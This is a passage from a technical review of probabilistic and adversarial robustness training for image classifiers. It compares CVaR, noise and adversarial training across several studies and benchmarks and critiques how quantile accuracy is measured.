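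This ramp is Lipschitz, with steepest slope 1/κ, but it is a function of the score on one perturbed input, whereas the ramp loss of Raman and colleagues is a function of the error share. The score ramp relaxes the jump between a wrong and a right answer but keeps the worst case over perturbations. If a classifier's scores are only −1 and +1 and κ is 1, it equals the worst-case loss, so proper learners fail on the same classes as before. It is also awkward to train with, because its gradient is zero at any perturbation the network already misclassifies. Such a perturbation contributes nothing to the attack or the weight update, whereas cross-entropy still has a large gradient there.

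The inconsistency of cross-entropy may matter little in practice. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, under reasonable conditions on the data, a convex loss is consistent if and only if the best robust classifier is unique in a certain sense. The ambiguous image breaks this condition because always answering +1 and always answering −1 are equally good. If instead 60% of people call the image +1, the lowest cross-entropy is 0.673, while any score that changes sign within the perturbation set has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693. A network trained to within 0.02 of the minimum must then output +1 throughout the set. Such exact ties are probably rare in photographs of clearly different objects.

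The CVaR of the cross-entropy has the same defect when used as a substitute for the ramp loss. If the score is 0.001 on half of the ambiguous image's perturbations and −0.001 on the rest, the CVaR is about 0.69, almost its lowest value. The ramp loss is 1 for every ρ up to 1/2, although a constant output would reduce it to 1/2. Replacing the cross-entropy inside the CVaR with the ramp function of the score fixes the problem in this example, but it also removes the gradient on the perturbations that the network misclassifies.

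## Measuring clean accuracy and robustness: what the experiments show

Cross-entropy can be close to its minimum while the loss it replaces is high, so a low training loss doesn't show how good a network is. Researchers have to count mistakes on test images, and the result depends heavily on which mistakes they count.

### What to record

An evaluation needs to report at least clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and quantile accuracy. Robey and colleagues proposed quantile accuracy as the main measure of robustness to random perturbations and estimated it from 100 random draws per image.

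Leaving out clean, quantile or adversarial accuracy can hide a serious weakness. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had 94.4% clean accuracy, but its quantile accuracy was lower, as it was right on 99% of perturbations for only 79.2% of images. Its average accuracy over noisy copies was 91.3%, which hides much of this weakness because many images are misclassified in a few of their copies. Their network trained with CVaR had a quantile accuracy of 88.6%, yet an attacker could fool it on more than 99% of images. An adversarially trained network does best under attack but misclassifies one unaltered image in six, which only the clean accuracy shows.

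The estimate of quantile accuracy is rough when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.01, an image passes if at most one of its 100 copies fails. An image that fails on 2% of perturbations therefore passes about 40% of the time. An image that fails on exactly 1% should pass, but it is rejected about 26% of the time. Some of these errors cancel over 10,000 test images, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

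### The first test of CVaR training

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The attack is PGD. The table's figures are percentages of test images, except in the second column, which gives the average accuracy over noisy copies.

| Training method | Clean | Noisy copies | Quantile, ρ = 0.1 | Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | Under attack |
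|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| Tilted loss | 93.2 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| L^q norm | 85.1 | 84.4 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial training | 84.4 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| DALE | 84.8 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 50.0 |
| CVaR | 93.8 | 93.8 | 91.5 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

CVaR training lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy, while adversarial training lost 10. CVaR training also had the highest quantile accuracy at both tolerances. Robey and colleagues report that it leads every other method by more than six points at ρ = 0.01, but its lead over DALE, an earlier adversarial training method by some of the same researchers, is 5.65 points. They also say the lead grows as ρ shrinks, which is true against ordinary training (from 5.1 to 9.4 points) but not against DALE (from 7.7 to 5.65).

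The last column shows that the network trained with CVaR was no harder to attack than an ordinary one, as expected, since small regions of errors barely change the CVaR loss.

On the other two data sets, SVHN and MNIST, adversarial training loses so little clean accuracy that there is hardly any trade-off to ease. On SVHN, CVaR reached 95.0% clean accuracy and 91.7% quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01, while DALE reached 93.9% and 89.2%. Under attack, DALE classified 52% of images correctly and CVaR 3%. On MNIST, where the perturbation limit was much larger (0.3), CVaR had 99.3% clean accuracy and adversarial training 99.2%, and their quantile accuracy was almost the same. Under attack, CVaR's accuracy was 26% and adversarial training's was 94%. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice on MNIST unless a fraction of a point of clean accuracy is very valuable.

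### Changing the tolerance

If the tolerance ρ really moves a network between average-case and worst-case training, reducing it should raise adversarial accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues report this pattern from a sweep over ρ. Bungert and colleagues ran their own sweep with a modified version of the same code. They trained each network three times, chose the version with the best clean accuracy on validation data, and compared the original method with the repaired one, which keeps the unaltered image in the loss. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these averages:

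| Training tolerance ρ | Method | Clean | Under attack | Quantile, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Original | 81.7 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| 0.01 | Repaired | 80.7 | 0.2 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | Original | 88.3 | 0.2 | 78.3 |
| 0.1 | Repaired | 88.2 | 0.1 | 78.8 |
| 0.3 | Original | 90.0 | 7.2 | 80.9 |
| 0.3 | Repaired | 90.4 | 11.8 | 80.9 |
| 0.5 | Original | 90.7 | 2.0 | 81.6 |
| 0.5 | Repaired | 91.5 | 1.9 | 81.2 |

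A stricter tolerance lowered clean accuracy here without improving robustness of either kind. The networks trained at ρ = 0.01 did worse than the others even at their own training goal, classifying 99% of perturbations correctly. This looks like a failure of the training algorithm, which uses 20 draws per image and an unstable cut-off α, rather than a loss of accuracy that robustness requires.

MNIST fits the expected pattern better. As ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.01, the original method's accuracy under attack rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and clean accuracy stayed between 99.2% and 99.3%. But adversarial training reaches 94% under attack, so the sweep covers only a small part of the distance between the average case and the worst case, even on an easy data set.

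The repair, which gives the loss a stronger theoretical guarantee, had no consistent effect on clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy by 1.1 points at ρ = 0.01 and raised it by 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5.

Bungert and colleagues' best result is still some evidence that a relaxed loss can help. At ρ = 0.5, the original method's quantile accuracy was within a point of the 82.3% that Robey and colleagues measured for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 6.4 points higher. But its quantile accuracy was 7 points below the 88.6% that Robey and colleagues had reported for CVaR. They did not report the tolerance they used for CVaR, so the two results may come from very different training objectives.

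### A benchmark with 229 networks

*PRBench* compares 13 training methods on seven data sets and ten network architectures, with 229 trained networks in total. Its test of adversarial accuracy is stronger than the one in the earlier experiments because it includes AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reaches 83.8% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with adversarial training, compared with 89.9% and 0% with CVaR.

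The CVaR network classified 41.8% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack and 33.5% under a twenty-step one, but 0% under the C&W attack, which uses a different loss. PGD had therefore missed errors that C&W found, probably because the gradient of the cross-entropy gave it poor directions to follow. The same effect may explain the odd 7% and 12% in Bungert and colleagues' table at ρ = 0.3, since they used only PGD.

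In *PRBench*, CVaR training takes about twice as long as PGD adversarial training, although Robey and colleagues describe it as needing much less computation. One pass through the training data (an epoch) takes 61 seconds for CVaR and 30 seconds for PGD. Training on random noise takes 3 seconds, the same as ordinary training, and AT-PR, which looks for the widest region of errors, takes 160 seconds. Over the benchmark's 100 epochs, total training time ranges from about five minutes for random noise to almost four and a half hours for AT-PR.

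The main conclusion of *PRBench* is that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free". Every adversarially trained ResNet-18 in its CIFAR-10 comparison has a quantile accuracy of at least 97.8% at ρ = 0.01, compared with 94.9% for noise training, 92.6% for CVaR and 89.8% for ordinary training. *PRBench* cautiously proposes from this pattern that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target random noise.

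Robey and colleagues use a different measure with the same name. Their CVaR network beat adversarial training by six points on that measure, which does not necessarily contradict this result.

### Counting the images that the network gets wrong

*PRBench* computes quantile accuracy only over images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation, while Robey and colleagues compute it over all test images. The difference is large for adversarially trained networks, because they misclassify more clean images, and *PRBench* excludes these.

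A classifier that labels every image "frog" has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. It is correct on every frog image and stays correct under every perturbation of those images, so its quantile accuracy, as *PRBench* defines it, is 100%, higher than that of any real network in the benchmark.

Multiplying *PRBench*'s quantile accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network gets right both when clean and on at least 99% of perturbations. The following table gives this share for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training, searches for the perturbations that most change the network's output probabilities. ALP adds a penalty when the network's outputs differ on two versions of an image.

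| Training method | Clean | Quantile, correct images only | Quantile, all images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (uniform) | 94.2 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 0.0 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6 | 98.1 | 85.9 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 44.0 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 83.8 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 46.3 |
| TRADES | 83.3 | 98.2 | 81.9 | 49.0 |
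| ALP | 74.0 | 97.9 | 72.4 | 48.4 |

Training on one random perturbation per image, which minimises the average-case loss, moves from eighth to first among the ten methods compared. PGD adversarial training falls three points behind ordinary training. It is robust to random noise on the images it classifies correctly, but its clean accuracy is 11 points lower. KL-PGD, ordinary training and AT-PR are about a point apart, too close to rank from single percentages.

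The multiplication leaves out images that the network misclassifies when clean but classifies correctly under almost all perturbations. Bungert and colleagues found that such images are rare, so leaving them out matters little. The recalculated figure for adversarial training, 82.2%, is also close to the 82.3% that Robey and colleagues measured directly on their own network.

Dividing Robey and colleagues' quantile accuracies by the corresponding clean accuracies gives 94.4% for CVaR and 97.6% for adversarial training. On *PRBench*'s measure, adversarial training therefore also scores higher in their experiment, which removes most of the apparent contradiction between the two papers.

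*PRBench* leaves out images that the network misclassifies when clean, and defends this by criticising the evaluation code of Robey and colleagues, which includes them. It argues that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is "robustly wrong" and deserves no credit. That is right, but Robey and colleagues' formula already gives no credit in this case, because it compares the prediction on each perturbed copy with the true label. An image that is wrong on every copy therefore scores 0. Their results support this, since quantile accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy in any row of their three tables. If the code had given credit for consistent mistakes, the adversarially trained network would probably have scored close to 100%. Leaving out misclassified images raises the score of a network that makes many mistakes.

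Conditional accuracy is useful for measuring how likely a correct answer is to stay correct under noise, but an engineer who wants to know how often the deployed network is right needs the accuracy over all images.

The recalculated order also holds for transformers, a more recent type of network. *PRBench* reports CIFAR-10 results for five of them, all pretrained on other data. After the same multiplication, noise training comes first on all five, with quantile accuracies of 90.4% to 96.0% at ρ = 0.01. Ordinary training is second each time, 1 to 3 points behind, and PGD adversarial training is 9 to 15 points behind noise training. For the largest of these networks, an epoch takes 82 seconds with noise training and 950 seconds with adversarial training.

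### When the noise is stronger than in training

Adversarial training compares better when the perturbations at test time are larger than those in training. *PRBench* tests each network on uniform noise of up to 0.12, almost four times the training limit of 8/255. The next table gives approximate accuracy over noisy copies of all test images, again calculated by multiplying the benchmark's figure by clean accuracy. The networks are the same ResNet-18s, plus one trained on Gaussian noise within the 8/255 limit.

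| Training method | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| CVaR | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |

Adversarial training loses four points of accuracy between the weakest and the strongest noise, while uniform-noise training loses 27. The two are about equally accurate at a noise level between 0.08 and 0.10. CVaR is less accurate than uniform-noise training at every level, so concentrating on the worst perturbations did not make it more accurate on noise outside the training range.

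The perturbation distribution μ mattered more than the choice between average-case and CVaR training. Switching from uniform to Gaussian noise lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.3% but raised accuracy at the strongest noise level by 13 points, matching PGD adversarial training. Gaussian perturbations in *PRBench* are probably larger on average than uniform ones with the same limit, since the ordinary network makes more mistakes on them. When the test noise was also Gaussian, at 0.12, adversarial training was again more accurate, at about 77% against 66% for the network trained on Gaussian noise.

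Noise training could also use a larger radius, but *PRBench* does not test this for these networks. Its results therefore compare methods at a fixed training limit. They don't show which method is best when the level of strong noise is known in advance, since a user who expects noise of 0.12 would presumably train with noise of 0.12.

### Gaps between training and test data

*PRBench* also reports that CVaR and noise training generalise better than adversarial training, meaning their robustness to noise drops less from training images to test images. For uniform noise at 8/255, the drop is 3.9 points for CVaR, 4.8 for noise training, 6.2 for ordinary training and 11.4 for PGD adversarial training.

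These drops cannot refer only to correctly classified images, although the benchmark defines its scores that way. By that definition, ordinary training scores 97.64% on test images, so a drop of 6.24 points would mean 103.88% on training images. For adversarial training, the sum would be 111%. The drops make sense if they refer to all images, in which case they include some loss of ordinary accuracy on new data.

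On that reading, the network trained with noise correctly classifies about 98% of noisy copies of training images and 93% of noisy copies of test images, compared with about 93% and 89% for the CVaR network. CVaR's smaller drop from training to test accuracy is not an advantage, because its network is less accurate on both sets and fits its training images poorly. The smaller drop is more simply explained by the network having learned less than by the smoothness of the CVaR objective.

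A similar problem affects the benchmark's overall score, which is the average of seven measures rescaled to a common range. Clean accuracy counts for one seventh of the score, measures of noise robustness that leave out misclassified images count for two sevenths, and the drops between training and test data count for another two. With these equal weights, adversarial training methods score highest. *PRBench* also shows other weightings and notes that priorities depend on the application, but changing the weights does not correct the measures that leave out misclassified images.

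### Why the two studies disagree about noise training

One disagreement remains after the recalculation. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, CVaR beats noise training by 9 points of quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01, but in *PRBench*, noise training beats CVaR by 6 points.

Part of the difference is in the noise baseline. Robey and colleagues' noise-trained network scores almost the same as their ordinary one, with 79.19% against 79.17% at ρ = 0.01 and 86.35% for both at ρ = 0.1. In *PRBench*, training on noise raises the figure from 85.2% to 89.4%. It would be surprising if training on random perturbations didn't affect performance on them, so the earlier baseline may have been too weak, for example because of how the code applied the noise.

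The other part is the CVaR tolerance. Large values tended to do best in Robey and colleagues' cross-validation. A tolerance of 1 or more turns CVaR training into average-case training, so if they chose one that large, their CVaR network was a noise-trained network with 20 perturbations per image instead of one. Its quantile accuracy of 88.6% and clean accuracy of 93.8% are close to *PRBench*'s 89.4% and 94.2% for noise training. *PRBench* also used 20 perturbations per image for its own CVaR networks but doesn't report the tolerance. Their clean accuracy of 89.9% is close to the 90.0% that Bungert and colleagues got at ρ = 0.3, which would be a stricter setting.

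This explanation is inferred from similar numbers, and Robey and colleagues could refute it by publishing the tolerance they chose. If it is correct, the three studies agree that averaging over random perturbations works better in practice than concentrating on the worst of them, at least with 20 draws and the current algorithm.

The results for ordinary training also differ between the two studies. Quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01 is 79.2% in one and 85.2% in the other, for the same architecture, data set and perturbation limit. This six-point gap is as large as most of the differences between methods, so only comparisons within a single study are reliable.

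### What adversarial training costs on current models

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10 or 11 points in these experiments, which used one small network and a basic training method. *VanillaBench* measures the drop for the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. It compares each model's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

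| Data set and perturbation limit | Models | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and the drop in clean accuracy is roughly twice as large. The robust model does better in only two of the comparisons, by 0.4 points each.

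These figures are imprecise partly because the reference accuracies are. For about half of the models, *VanillaBench* found no ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one, which changes the CIFAR-100 result by 3.5 points. The ordinary ImageNet networks use their original training recipes, and better ones now exist, so the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet may be larger than 8.5 points. In an earlier version of the table, one robust network appeared to beat its ordinary counterpart by 21 points, until the benchmark corrected the counterpart's accuracy to 93.02%.

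The best models are a harder test for relaxed losses than the ResNet-18 baselines. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 93.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as Robey and colleagues' CVaR network, and classifies 75.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack. It is a much larger network, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two losses. But the model does show that high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 no longer requires giving up adversarial robustness. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model.

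### Which experiments test a Lipschitz loss

All of these studies train with cross-entropy, so the table groups the methods by the loss each would minimise if the 0–1 loss replaced cross-entropy.

| Training method | Corresponding loss | Lipschitz in the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Average-case | Yes, L = 1/2 |
| CVaR, ρ below 1 | Ramp | Yes, L = 1/(2ρ) |
| CVaR, ρ of 1 or more | Average-case, rescaled | Yes |
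| Repaired CVaR | Ramp plus clean error | No, but ERM still learns |
| Tilted loss | Tilted average | Yes, for a finite tilt |
| L^q norm, q above 1 | Power of the error share | No |
| Entropic value at risk | Stricter than the ramp | No |
| Adversarial training, TRADES, DALE, KL-PGD, ALP | Worst-case or a variant of it | No |
| AT-PR | Widest region of errors | No |

The evidence on Lipschitz losses comes from noise training, CVaR and the tilted loss. The network that Robey and colleagues trained with the tilted loss kept 93.2% clean accuracy but had lower quantile accuracy than an ordinarily trained network. No experiment here uses the squared or exponential loss of Raman and colleagues. *PRBench* has no separate row for entropic value at risk in its CIFAR-10 results, so they don't show whether that measure's stricter penalty helps.

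The theory in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* concerns the average-case loss, but its implementation is closer to adversarial training, so its results are better evidence for a modified form of adversarial training than for a relaxed loss. The paper reports a consistent improvement in robustness to random perturbations, and reports that its weighting of examples can also improve ordinary PGD training.

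The experiments also don't compare the Lipschitz losses with adversarial training at a smaller radius, which is an important alternative. In Robey and colleagues' experiments and in *PRBench*, all adversarial training on colour images used attacks of up to 8/255. In the model with two Gaussian classes, a relaxed loss at that radius gives the same classifier as adversarial training at a much smaller one. Adversarial training at 1/255 or 2/255 would probably recover much of the lost clean accuracy while keeping some resistance to attacks, whereas the CVaR and noise-trained networks have none at 8/255. At *PRBench*'s speed, each such network would take at most about 50 minutes to train.
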